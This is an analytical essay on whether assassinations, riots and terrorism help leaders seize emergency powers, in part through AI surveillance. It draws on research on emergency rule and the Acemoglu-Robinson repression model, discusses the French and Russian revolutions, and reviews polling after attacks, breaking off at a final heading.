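# Whether crises of political violence enable emergency seizures of power using AI surveillance

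## The claim, step by step

Governments that face assassinations, riots or terrorist attacks often take on powers they do not normally hold. The law usually provides for this, and about 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain explicit rules for emergencies, according to *State of Emergency* (2024), an economic study of such rules. Some leaders have gone further and used a crisis to weaken courts, parliaments and elections. It is less clear how much the violence itself contributes to such outcomes. The legal scholar Aziz Huq observes in *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* that politicians often claim terrorism leads to democratic decline, with little theory or data to support the claim.

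Recent versions of this worry involve artificial intelligence. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argued that a US president could combine emergency powers with automated enforcement using today's tools, while Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) concerns far more capable systems that do not yet exist. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also warned of the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as saying.

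### The chain

Spelled out in full, the claim has seven steps.

1. *Violence occurs.* Political violence means violence for a political end: assassination, terrorism, riots or armed revolt. The bombings of Russian apartment buildings in 1999 are an example.
2. *The public accepts harsher rule.* The claim supposes that frightened people put up with curfews, searches and bans, and that the government gives them a reason to. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the main reason. Hungary's government has kept up successive emergencies since 2015, over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* notes that they often brought powers unrelated to the crisis at hand, which is what one would expect of a pretext.
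3. *The executive gains emergency or counter-terrorism powers.* A state of emergency is a legal condition, declared for a crisis, that gives the executive powers it normally lacks. President George W. Bush declared one three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the history project Securing Europe recounts. Ordinary counter-terrorism laws can have similar effects with no declaration at all.
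4. *Enforcers obey.* These are the soldiers, police, officials and technicians whose obedience a ruler needs. When President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he needed troops to seize the National Assembly, and some of the security forces hesitated.
5. *Surveillance finds opponents.* AI surveillance is the use of machine learning to identify, track, link or rate people from collected data. Moscow introduced face recognition on its metro as a way to pay fares. By 2022 it had led police to 141 residents whom they detained for taking part in protests, according to Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison of six AI systems in different countries.
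6. *Penalties follow.* Automated enforcement means penalties or restrictions that a system's output triggers with little or no human judgement. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a US visa and issues an enforcement action against each of them.
7. *The powers outlast the crisis.* Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still running in the United States. Mamulashvili, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, writes that temporary surveillance measures almost never disappear. A lingering emergency is not by itself a seizure of power, though.

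Surveillance systems also make mistakes, which matter for the last three steps. A false positive is a harmless person whom the system flags as a threat. Sania and colleagues report that a welfare-fraud detector tested in Amsterdam made this kind of error, and that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. A false negative is a real threat that the system misses, such as an armed attacker who walks past a camera without triggering an alert.

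Someone who finds every step plausible can easily overestimate the likelihood of the whole sequence. If an attack has happened and each of the six remaining steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all six will happen about 26 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and the steps are not independent, since a leader whose loyalists already run the police and the courts is more likely to succeed at several of them.

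The chain is also only one route. Huq describes three ways terrorism might damage democracy, and only one involves emergency powers. In the second, a government reorganises its security agencies after an attack in ways that make later abuse easier, for instance by dropping the need for a judge's approval. In the third, fear of terrorism helps populist parties that reject the legitimacy of any opposition at elections. The emergency route is the most famous, but Huq considers it the least promising explanation. A leader can also start partway along the chain, as Yoon did when he made his declaration without a preceding attack or riot.

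### What counts as a seizure

An emergency seizure of power is the use of a crisis to take or keep power beyond what the constitution allows or the crisis requires. A seizure can therefore be lawful on paper if it exceeds only what the crisis requires. In Turkey, after the failed military coup of July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government ruled under a state of emergency for two years. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the government carried out mass purges and closed media outlets, and during the emergency the country amended its constitution to replace the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. Voters approved the change in a referendum while the government was restricting political activity.

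A self-coup is a narrower term, meaning a sitting leader's illegal grab for more power or a longer stay in office. Yoon's declaration was an attempt at one. The political scientists John Chin and Joseph Wright, in an article that Asia Times republished, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's. Autocratisation is the broadest of these terms and means a measurable decline in a country's democratic institutions, whether sudden or gradual. After 2010, for example, Hungary's government gradually brought courts, media and universities under its influence.

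A strongman or a technocratic group may take power. A strongman is a single leader whose rule rests more on personal authority than on institutions. Erdoğan, who has governed with sweeping decree powers since 2018, is a common example. A technocratic group is a small body of officers, officials or technical experts that claims power on grounds of competence, such as a military council that says only it can restore order.

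### Three questions in one

People arguing about this subject often treat three questions as one: whether violence raises the chance of emergency rule, whether emergency rule raises the chance of a seizure of power, and whether AI raises the chance that a seizure succeeds or lasts. Evidence on one question is little help in answering the others, and its quality falls sharply from the first question to the third.

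The claim that violence leads to emergency rule is fairly well supported. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely. Government repression generally increased substantially after a declaration. But governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike them, which fits poorly with the idea that the public welcomes harsher rule. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more additional attacks, so emergency rule may itself lead to more violence.

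The main statistical evidence that emergency rule leads to democratic damage comes from Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020). It used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That increase is relative to the risk in an ordinary year. If the ordinary risk were 4 percent (a number chosen only for illustration), the risk in an emergency year would be 7 percent, so most emergency years would still pass without erosion. Erosion also includes more than seizures of power. The association could also arise because leaders who already mean to weaken democracy are quicker to declare emergencies.

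For *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali collected 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13 percent, unlawful under the country's own emergency rules. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, which fits the worry about political violence. But 13 percent is not the rate at which emergencies turn into seizures of power, because an unlawful emergency may not lead to a seizure and a lawful one may, as Turkey's did.

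There is no comparable statistic for AI. Sania and colleagues found that a security crisis had preceded three of the six systems they studied: a policing platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, a network of licence-plate cameras in the United States, and an Israeli military system for identifying militants in Gaza. This suggests that crises help to get such systems built, but it does not show that the systems help anyone to take power. The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that might restrain such practices for later work. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, adds that six systems are too few to generalise from.

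Whether a seizure of power succeeds is also a separate question from whether it lasts. Moscow's surveillance system helped police find protesters under a government that had been secure for years. That is evidence about how long a ruler can stay in power, but it is barely relevant to whether a contested seizure would succeed in its first days, when the outcome may depend on a few army units.

### Exploited, provoked and staged violence

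A ruler can exploit violence that others began. Turkey's coup attempt was real and violent, but the government's response extended far beyond the military. Huq lists 9,000 police officers, 2,745 judges and 21,000 private-school teachers among those it purged or detained, though few of the teachers probably had much to do with the coup attempt.

Provoking violence means making someone else more likely to commit it, as when police attack a peaceful march and the march becomes a riot. Direct proof of intent is rare, so Rooney used statistics in *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*. Because conflict can itself lead to stronger emergency powers, he needed a cause of those powers that conflict had not produced, and he used how specific each country's constitution is. He concluded that emergency powers give leaders an incentive to foment conflict. He mostly studied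 external conflict, so the result is only indirect support for the idea that governments stir up riots at home. He also found that wider executive discretion helps against domestic terrorism but encourages overreactions that increase transnational attacks, which suggests that a government can provoke violence without meaning to.

Staged violence is violence that a government carries out or invents and then blames on its enemies. Huq notes doubts about whether Russia's security service was behind the 1999 apartment bombings, and historians similarly disagree about who was behind the Reichstag fire of 1933. An easier method is to announce a plot that nobody can check. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) counts alleged coup plots separately, partly because authorities often use such allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders.

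Whether a government staged the violence may hardly matter for the later steps of the chain, since people who believe in an attack will fear it whoever planned it. But if a government did stage it, the wish for power came first and led to the violence, so the case is not evidence that violence causes seizures of power.

Motives are harder to separate than this suggests. *Freedom of Expression and Terror* (2020) gives two explanations for why states restrict rights after an attack. They may believe that safety and freedom trade off against each other, or opportunistic politicians may use the attack as a pretext. Both can be true of the same government, since one minister may fear another attack while a colleague has wanted the new powers for years. Both can even be true of the same person. Huq describes a senior lawyer in the US intelligence community who, after a push for access to encrypted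 messages had failed, privately advised colleagues to wait for an attack in which encryption had visibly hindered the police. The lawyer may well have believed that encryption endangered the public, even as he waited for a crisis that would help him win the argument for access.

So a government can sincerely fear a threat and still abuse its powers, or it can exploit a threat that is real. It is more useful to ask whether the new powers fit the threat, whom the government uses them against, and whether they end. Even these signs need careful interpretation. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies on the misuse of government powers*, found that natural disasters of a given severity kill more people where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power,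 but they inferred this motive from death tolls rather than observing it.

### What "enable" means

A crisis enabled a seizure of power if the seizure would have been less likely without it. The crisis need not have made the outcome certain, and the leader need not have planned for it. In symbols, P(seizure | crisis) > P(seizure | no crisis) for the same country under otherwise similar conditions.

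This modest standard is hard to meet because nobody can observe the same country without the crisis. Huq doubts that the best-known cases meet it. Erdoğan had purged opponents on a smaller scale before 2016, and fear of terrorism was only part of why Russians wanted a strong leader like Vladimir Putin. Huq argues that a leader with little commitment to democracy might abandon it eventually, even without a crisis.

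However, "sooner or later" could mean a long delay, which would give rivals time to organise and voters another chance to remove the leader. The Israel Democracy Institute mostly describes emergencies as accelerating a decline that was already under way. Whether that counts as enabling a seizure of power depends on how much sooner the seizure happens. Bringing it forward by ten years makes a real difference to whether it happens at all, but bringing it forward by a month probably doesn't.

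The same test applies to AI. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson, whom Huq discusses, argued that new technology had driven the growth of state surveillance in the United States and that particular attacks mattered little. Huq replies that the attacks of 2001 led to new surveillance programmes, most of which later became part of ordinary law and a baseline for judging later proposals. His reply seems right about the rules for using the technology, which might have been different without the attacks, though the technology itself would have arrived anyway.

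### The crises nobody remembers

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often attacks lead to the collapse of a democracy. Suppose that 100 democracies suffer a grave attack and five of them collapse. A historian who studies only those five will find an attack before every collapse and may conclude that attacks reliably lead to collapse, even though the other 95 democracies survived. The historian also needs to look at democracies that suffered no attack. If three in 100 of those collapsed as well, the attacks would account for at most two of the five collapses.

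The Israel Democracy Institute's comparison covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had already experienced substantial autocratisation. It can therefore show how emergencies were used during a democratic decline, but not how often emergencies lead to one. The institute says many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

Records of coups give a somewhat fuller picture because they include failures. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. But such records leave out crises in which nobody tried to take power, which makes crises look more likely to lead to seizures of power than they are. They can also easily miss the slow erosion of democracy, which has the opposite effect.

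A failed coup can also strengthen the ruler it targeted. Timoneda and co-authors argue that in dictatorships, a failed coup gives the ruler an opening to concentrate power. They note that about half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed to unseat the incumbent. After Turkey's failed 2016 coup, Erdoğan emerged from the state of emergency with a stronger presidency than he had before the coup.

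## Inequality, revolution and the choice to repress

A government that faces riots or revolt can use force or give its opponents some of what they want. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005) presents an influential formal model of that choice in an undemocratic country where a small, rich elite rules a poor majority.

### The model

The poor in this country cannot vote, but they can strike, riot and, in the extreme case, revolt. Their ability to do this varies over time. Ordinary men have weapons during a war and lose them when the army sends them home, and a harvest failure or a depression can bring crowds onto the streets for a while.

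While the danger lasts, the elite can promise to share more of its income while staying in power, create a democracy, or repress the unrest. The promise is weak because the elite can break it once the danger has passed. Democracy is harder to take back because the poor then have votes and build parties that they will fight to keep. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Democratization or Repression* that small concessions may also fail because they look like weakness and encourage larger demands.

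In the model, the rich are a share δ of the population and receive a share θ of all income. A revolution always succeeds and takes everything from the rich, but it destroys a share μ of the country's income. The poor would then divide 1 − μ among themselves instead of 1 − θ, so they gain from revolting when θ > μ.

The elite does a similar calculation. Under democracy the poor majority sets a tax rate τ and shares out the proceeds equally, minus some waste C(τ), measured as a share of average income. The rich pay τθ and get back only δ(τ − C(τ)). Repression costs everyone a share κ of their income, and in the basic model it always works. Repression is therefore the cheaper option for the rich when

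κ < [τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ)] / θ.

An example with invented numbers shows how the options compare. A society has 100 people with an average income of 100, and the richest ten receive half of the total (δ = 0.1, θ = 0.5). A revolution would destroy 45 percent of income. A democracy would tax at 30 percent, with waste of 0.045. The elite has an even chance of being able to break any promise it makes.

| Outcome | Income of each rich person | Income of each poor person |
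|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 500 | 55.6 |
| Promise of a 30 percent tax | 437.8 on average | 60.0 on average |
| Revolution | 0 | 61.1 |
| Democracy | 375.5 | 64.4 |
| Repression, κ = 0.30 | 350 | 38.9 |
| Repression, κ = 0.15 | 425 | 47.2 |

The poor would revolt if nothing changed. The promise would not stop them, because it is worth 60.0 to them and revolution is worth 61.1, but democracy would. The elite must therefore choose between democracy and repression. Under the formula, it represses if repression costs less than about 25 percent of income, so it would concede democracy at a cost of 30 percent and repress at 15 percent.

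A more dangerous threat of revolution does not always lead to a bigger concession. If a revolution destroyed only 40 percent of income, each poor person would get 66.7 from it, which is more than they would get under democracy. No concession in the model would then prevent a revolt, and the elite would repress at almost any cost.

Higher inequality gives the poor more to gain from revolt, but it also gives the rich more to lose from democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expected transitions to democracy to be most common at moderate levels of inequality, where the poor have reason to protest and the rich would not lose too much by giving way.

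### What the model leaves out

The model does not cover AI, so applying it here is an inference. If machine learning lets a government find organisers with fewer police and less disruption, κ falls, and an elite that would have conceded might repress instead. Only the elite's own losses affect its decision, so tools that shifted the losses from a crackdown onto its opponents would have the same effect.

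But κ includes every loss that repression causes, such as strikes and lost trade, and cheaper surveillance reduces only some of these. In the example, a government that loses 30 percent of income by repressing would have to cut that loss by about five percentage points before its choice changed. The algebra cannot show whether AI surveillance suppresses unrest at all, which requires empirical evidence.

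The model also relies heavily on the assumption that repression always works. In December 1989 the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu used the military against protesters, and the army changed sides. Acemoglu and Robinson give this example alongside the Chinese government's use of tanks in Tiananmen Square six months earlier, and they relax the assumption in a later version of the model. The loyalty of enforcers may matter more than the cost of paying and equipping them.

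One more participant barely changes the outcome of a revolt, so each person has a reason to stay at home and let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that those who take part receive private benefits. *Game Theoretical Models of Revolution and Democratization*, a thesis reviewing such models (Yildirim, 2012), describes an alternative in which joining becomes worthwhile once enough other people have joined. If that is right, surveillance might prevent a revolt by deterring the first few hundred people, even if a full-sized revolt remained as hard to crush as ever.

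Acemoglu and Robinson use the same reasoning to explain coups as they do to explain how democracies begin. A rich minority that loses from redistribution may get a brief chance to seize power, perhaps during an economic crisis. Voters could promise to tax it less, but they could break that promise once the chance had passed, so the minority may prefer a coup. In another article, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, they suggested that very unequal countries may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship.

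### The evidence on inequality

Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, checked whether events followed this sequence. They studied every transition to or from democracy that two standard datasets record between 1980 and 2000. They classed a transition to democracy as distributive conflict if poorer groups, or organisations representing them, had threatened the rulers with demands for redistribution, and if the growing burden of repressing them seemed to have persuaded the rulers to compromise or leave.

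In the first dataset, 36 of 65 transitions to democracy, or 55 percent, met this generous standard. If 17 doubtful cases are counted as not meeting it, the figure falls to 29 percent. Niger was one of the doubtful cases because its protesters were mostly civil servants and students resisting austerity, and the poor seem to have played little part.

Breakdowns of democracy are more relevant to emergency seizures of power, but the model explains them less well. The same dataset has 19 breakdowns. In four of them, elites acted to stop redistribution, as in Bolivia in 1980, when a right-wing military faction took power after a leftist had won the election. In three more, authoritarian leaders appealed to the poor against the elite. The other 12 were not about redistribution, and many were struggles within the elite, often with the army acting in its own interest. The second dataset fits the model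 better, with eight elite reactions among 20 breakdowns, so the result depends partly on what counts as a democracy.

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed congress in April 1992, during an economic crisis and an insurgency by the Shining Path guerrillas. Some business leaders opposed this self-coup at first, but most poor people did not. In one survey that year, almost 76 percent of low-income respondents supported his plan for constitutional reform. The case does not fit easily with the idea that the rich are behind self-coups.

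Haggard and Kaufman, however, looked only at cases in which the regime changed. Their data leave out elites that put down a revolt and stayed in power, so the study cannot show how often repression works or whether its cost affects the decision to use it, which is the part of the model that matters most for arguments about AI.

Ansell and Samuels (2018) reject the idea that the rich have so much to fear from democracy. They argue that it protects property better than dictatorship does, and that economic elites often design democratic institutions to suit themselves. In earlier work summarised by Haggard and Kaufman, which used samples covering 1850 to 1993 and 1955 to 2004, they found that concentrated land ownership made democratisation less likely but greater income inequality made it more likely. They argue that rising income inequality can be a sign of a new business class, which challenges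 the landowners in power. If they are right, the model's single number θ combines two kinds of inequality that have opposite effects.

The strongest statistical case against inequality is its link to democratic erosion, a slower kind of damage in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) uses a main sample of 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020, with 1,922 country-years and 23 spells of erosion. In any given year, a country as equal as Sweden had a 4 percent chance of being in such a spell, compared with 8.4 percent at the US level of inequality and 31 percent at South Africa's. The chance of a spell beginning in a given year is much lower, since the average spell lasted nine years.

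The association held up across more than 100 statistical models, including one that compared each country with itself over time. Political polarisation explained only part of it. Older democracies were no safer than young ones, although age used to protect democracies well against coups.

Rau and Stokes seem to measure a real risk factor, but their result is weak support for Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why democracies fail. They left out democracies that fell to coups, the event Acemoglu and Robinson's model describes. They also propose a quite different process, in which voters who feel left behind lose faith in courts and parliaments and then tolerate a leader who attacks those institutions. Some of these leaders go on to help the poor. Incomes in Bolivia became more equal under Evo Morales even as he eroded its democracy.

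Other researchers are more cautious. Schechtl (2025) called the research linking inequality to democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and looks at income rather than wealth. Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is enough*, found fairly robust evidence that support for democracy within a country is lower when income inequality is higher, which fits the idea of disillusioned voters. They found no effect of long-term trends in inequality. Rau and Stokes accept, in *Reply to Fiscella* (2025), that the mechanisms need more research.

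None of these studies follows a revolt through to the emergency government that comes after. In the classic examples, the French and Russian revolutions, the new rulers rather than the old elite governed by terror.

### France, 1789–1799

Before the revolution, France was unequal in law as well as in income. Nobles and clergy escaped many taxes, and peasants owed dues to their lords. These inequalities were old, but the crisis came when the crown ran out of money. King Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, a national assembly that had last met in 1614, to deal with the debt. A bad harvest in 1788 had also driven up the price of bread.

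In July 1789 the king gathered troops around Paris. On 14 July a crowd stormed the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison, with help from deserters from the French Guards. In August, while peasants were attacking manor houses, the new National Assembly abolished many of the nobility's privileges. The model fits these months fairly well. Inequality caused the grievances, debt and hunger created an opportunity to revolt, and the elite made concessions once it could not rely on its troops.

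The model explains much less of what came next. France went to war with Austria in April 1792, and as foreign armies advanced that summer, armed Parisians overthrew the monarchy. The Convention, a newly elected assembly, declared a republic and, in January 1793, executed the king. By spring France was also fighting Britain and Spain, and an attempt to conscript 300,000 men had set off a revolt in the Vendée region in the west.

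In April 1793 the Convention created the Committee of Public Safety, an emergency executive of nine deputies, later twelve, whose powers it renewed every month. In June the radical Jacobins expelled their main rivals from the Convention while armed crowds surrounded the building. Charlotte Corday assassinated the radical deputy Jean-Paul Marat in July, which strengthened calls for harsher measures, though the Committee and a special court for political crimes already existed. The Law of Suspects, passed in September, allowed local committees to arrest people for their words or associations. In October the Convention shelved its new constitution until peacetime.

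Courts passed about 17,000 death sentences during the Terror. Most were in regions of civil war, and most of the condemned were commoners, so war explains the pattern better than a conflict between rich and poor does. Organisation mattered too, because several thousand Jacobin clubs gave the government people in each town who would watch their neighbours and enforce its orders.

War only partly explains the repression. In June 1794 a new law took away defendants' right to a lawyer, and executions in Paris peaked that summer, even after a victory at Fleurus had greatly reduced the danger of invasion. By then many deputies feared they would be next. On 27 July they ordered the arrest of Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's most prominent member, and he was guillotined the next day. The Convention had never given up its right to replace the Committee, and it now cut back the Committee's powers.

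The Terror did not lead directly to a dictatorship. Bonaparte took power five years later, under a weaker government called the Directory, which had used troops to overturn election results in 1797. One of the five directors, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, wanted a stronger executive and needed a general to get it. On 9 November 1799, Sieyès and his fellow conspirators told the legislature of a Jacobin plot, moved it out of Paris for its safety and put Bonaparte in command of the troops. When deputies resisted the next day, soldiers drove them from the hall.

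The plot was a pretext, and French armies had already reduced the threat of invasion that autumn. Inequality may have contributed even here, since people who had bought land confiscated from the church and nobility wanted a government that would protect their purchases. But the army's position probably mattered more, because ten years of revolution had left it as the only institution that could decide who governed.

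### Russia, 1917–1918

In Russia, noble families still owned large amounts of land that peasants had wanted for generations. It took the First World War to turn this grievance into a revolution. By 1917 the war had killed well over a million Russian soldiers, and food was short in the capital, Petrograd. Strikes and bread protests began there on 8 March. Three days later troops fired on the crowds, and the next day whole regiments mutinied. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March.

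The Provisional Government that replaced him kept fighting the war and put off both land reform and elections. It had little force of its own, because the old police had collapsed and many soldiers took orders from the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. The Bolsheviks, Lenin's disciplined Marxist party, promised peace and land, and their membership grew roughly tenfold between March and the autumn. They gained control of a military committee the Petrograd Soviet had set up, officially to defend the city, and used it to seize the capital on 7 November.

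Inequality alone does not easily explain this outcome. In the election for a Constituent Assembly that began later in November, the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had the strongest support among peasants, won about 40 percent of the vote, and the Bolsheviks won about a quarter. But the Bolsheviks had the soldiers in and around the big cities on their side, and in January 1918 they shut the assembly down after a single sitting.

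The economist John Roemer modelled the revolution as a contest in which Lenin offers people a new income distribution and the tsar threatens them with penalties. As Yildirim explains, Roemer assumes that Lenin has enough charisma to make his supporters act together. Roemer therefore takes for granted the coordination that a party organisation provides.

Most of the means of repression existed before the attack that wounded Lenin. A decree of November 1917 closed hostile newspapers, supposedly only until life returned to normal. In December the government founded the Cheka, a political police force that was soon shooting people without trial. By the summer of 1918 the government was fighting both a civil war and peasants who resisted the seizure of their grain. On 11 August Lenin ordered officials in Penza province to hang at least a hundred rich peasants in public.

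On 30 August an assassin killed Moisei Uritsky, the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and someone shot and badly wounded Lenin in Moscow. The Cheka executed Fanny Kaplan for shooting Lenin, though some historians doubt that she did it. On 5 September the government issued its decree on Red Terror, which ordered the shooting of people linked to enemy organisations and the confinement of "class enemies" in concentration camps. Estimates of the number killed over the next two months run to 10,000 or more.

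The attacks very likely made the terror larger and faster. The Bolsheviks had already ruled for ten months, so the attacks did not put them in power, and Lenin's order to Penza suggests that mass killing would have grown without the attacks. Weimar Germany survived several assassinations in the early 1920s, which shows that they do not have to lead to terror. The Russian case is better evidence that violence can help a new regime entrench itself than that it helps one take power.

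The two revolutions also differed in who could end the repression. French deputies could still vote to arrest Robespierre in 1794. By September 1918 the Bolsheviks had closed the Constituent Assembly and expelled the main rival socialist parties from the soviets' central executive, so no body outside their own party could remove them. They had named the Cheka an "extraordinary" commission, but its successors lasted as long as the Soviet Union did.

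## What political violence does to public opinion

An elected government that wants to rule more harshly after an attack has more reason to care what the public thinks than Lenin's government, which did not need voters to approve of the Red Terror. The usual account is that an attack frightens or angers people, who then support their leaders, tougher policing and more surveillance.

A rally effect is a rise in support for a country's leaders during a crisis. It does not always come with support for more surveillance or harsher policing. Someone may trust the president more after a bombing without wanting the police to read anyone's email. Someone else may want harsher policing and blame the president for not providing it.

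Fear and anger can also lead people to support different policies. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* reviews research in which angry people tended to favour retaliation, such as military action, while frightened people tended to favour precautions, such as ethnic profiling and deportation. Fear is therefore probably more useful than anger to a government that wants more surveillance.

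### How large the effects are

Godefroidt's meta-analysis combines the results of 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. Terrorism was associated with all the expected reactions, but only weakly. Its average correlation was 0.13 with hostility towards groups such as Muslims and immigrants, 0.13 with conservative attitudes, and 0.09 with rally effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Godefroidt translates this into a neutral person moving from 50 to about 57 on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the US Republican Party.

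Support for stricter security that limits civil liberties had one of the higher correlations, at 0.16. But these averages mix different kinds of evidence. The correlation with conservative attitudes was 0.18 when researchers measured how afraid or angry people felt about terrorism, but only 0.07 when they looked at exposure to a specific attack or to news of one. The lower figure is a better guide to how an attack changes attitudes, because people who already hold conservative views may feel threatened more easily. That would produce a correlation between feeling threatened and being conservative even if attacks changed nobody's mind.

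Rally effects are less dependable than they look. The correlation was 0.22 in studies of the attacks of 11 September 2001, 0.06 in the rest, and practically zero in Israel. Godefroidt concludes that the average mostly reflects Americans rallying around President Bush. Studies that found a rally also seem to have been more likely to be published. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) combined natural experiments and found that much of the European evidence for rallies came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo.

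Opinion on policy may respond more reliably. An online tool for British voters was already collecting thousands of people's political opinions a day when the attacks near London Bridge took place in 2017 and 2019. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, compared answers from around the time of each attack and found that both increased support for restrictive security policies. A government may therefore gain public support for tough measures without becoming more popular.

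It is unclear how far these findings apply to assassinations, riots or far-right attacks. Only 2 percent of the estimates in Godefroidt's data concerned far-right terrorism, and only seven studies took place in non-Western countries. Few studies followed opinion over time. Studies that waited at least a day before measuring hostility to other groups found a correlation less than half as large as studies that measured it immediately.

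### Liberty and security after September 2001

The best-known research on trading freedom for safety is Davis and Silver's *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). Their team telephoned 1,488 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002. According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84 percent were concerned about another attack, but almost 55 percent were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers if this meant limiting constitutional protections.

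Support varied widely from one power to another. About 71 percent of respondents wanted to make membership of a terrorist organisation a crime, and 54 percent supported a national identity card. But 66 percent opposed government monitoring of phone calls and e-mails, and 92 percent opposed investigations of nonviolent protesters. The last result suggests that even a frightened public will not accept every form of surveillance.

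Public willingness to trade liberty for security can vary widely with the wording of the poll question. In January 2002, 47 percent of Americans were willing to give up "basic civil liberties" for security, but in a poll from that spring cited by Gallup, 78 percent were willing to surrender "certain freedoms". Answers also differed in April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing. In one poll, 57 percent were willing to give up some civil liberties if necessary to curb terrorism, but in another only 38 percent supported more government surveillance of citizens.

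Many people also changed their answers when they heard an objection. Davis and Silver's interviewers asked supporters of detaining suspected foreign terrorists indefinitely to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, and 42 percent moved towards protecting civil liberties. The interviewers asked opponents to suppose that detention would prevent crimes, and 43 percent moved the other way. This suggests that a government's success in winning support after an attack depends partly on whether anyone prominent argues against it.

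Davis and Silver found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but that this depended on how much they trusted the government. Those with little trust were less willing to give up their rights, however threatened they felt. African Americans were more protective of civil liberties than white or Latino respondents at every level of perceived threat, perhaps because they also saw the government as a threat.

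Trust in the federal government did not stay high for long. In early 2001, about 30 percent of Americans said they trusted it most or all of the time. That share passed 60 percent after the attacks but had fallen back to about 30 percent by late 2004, according to an Independent Institute review of Davis's later book. The share of Americans willing to give up basic civil liberties also fell, from 47 percent in January 2002 to about 25 percent in 2011, as Spak (2011) reported in *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security*.

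A short-lived change in opinion can have lasting effects if the government acts quickly. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, in October 2001, before Davis and Silver began their interviews. The law did not depend on the public staying frightened for ten years, although lasting hostility to it might have made it harder to renew.

These polls asked about older methods such as wiretaps and searches, so applying their results to AI surveillance involves some guesswork. People might object more to a system that can watch everyone at once, or less because face recognition in a station is easier to ignore than a police officer at the door.

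### Protest and the vote in the 1960s

Riots can change elections as well as opinions. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, comparing counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties farther away. He focused on counties that were at least 90 percent white to see how white people voted. Nonviolent protests nearby raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

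Counties near riots might have been turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the riots' effect. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, violent protests broke out in more than a hundred places, but rain kept some people at home. By comparing wetter and drier areas, Wasow estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rain just before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no clear relationship with the vote, which makes it more likely that the riots caused the drop.

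Simpler comparisons of the same protests gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, but the election was close. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, using an effect of about two points, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of the simulations. The simulations count the votes Humphrey lost as votes for Nixon, though some may have gone to the segregationist George Wallace or to nobody.

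Humphrey was the sitting vice president, so the demand for order hurt the party in power, which voters replaced in an ordinary election. If Wasow is right, violence can create support for harsher policing and still hurt the incumbent.

Press coverage seems to explain part of why violent and nonviolent protest affect public opinion differently. Violence by protesters led newspapers to write about riots and disorder, while peaceful protest drew attention to civil rights, especially when police attacked the protesters. A government that beats peaceful marchers may therefore lose support, which gives an unscrupulous government a reason to want the marchers to use violence first.

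The political scientist Ryan Enos urged caution in applying these results today. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. He and his colleagues found that Los Angeles voters became more supportive of some education spending after the 1992 riot there, so a riot does not always push voters to the right.

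### When people blame the government

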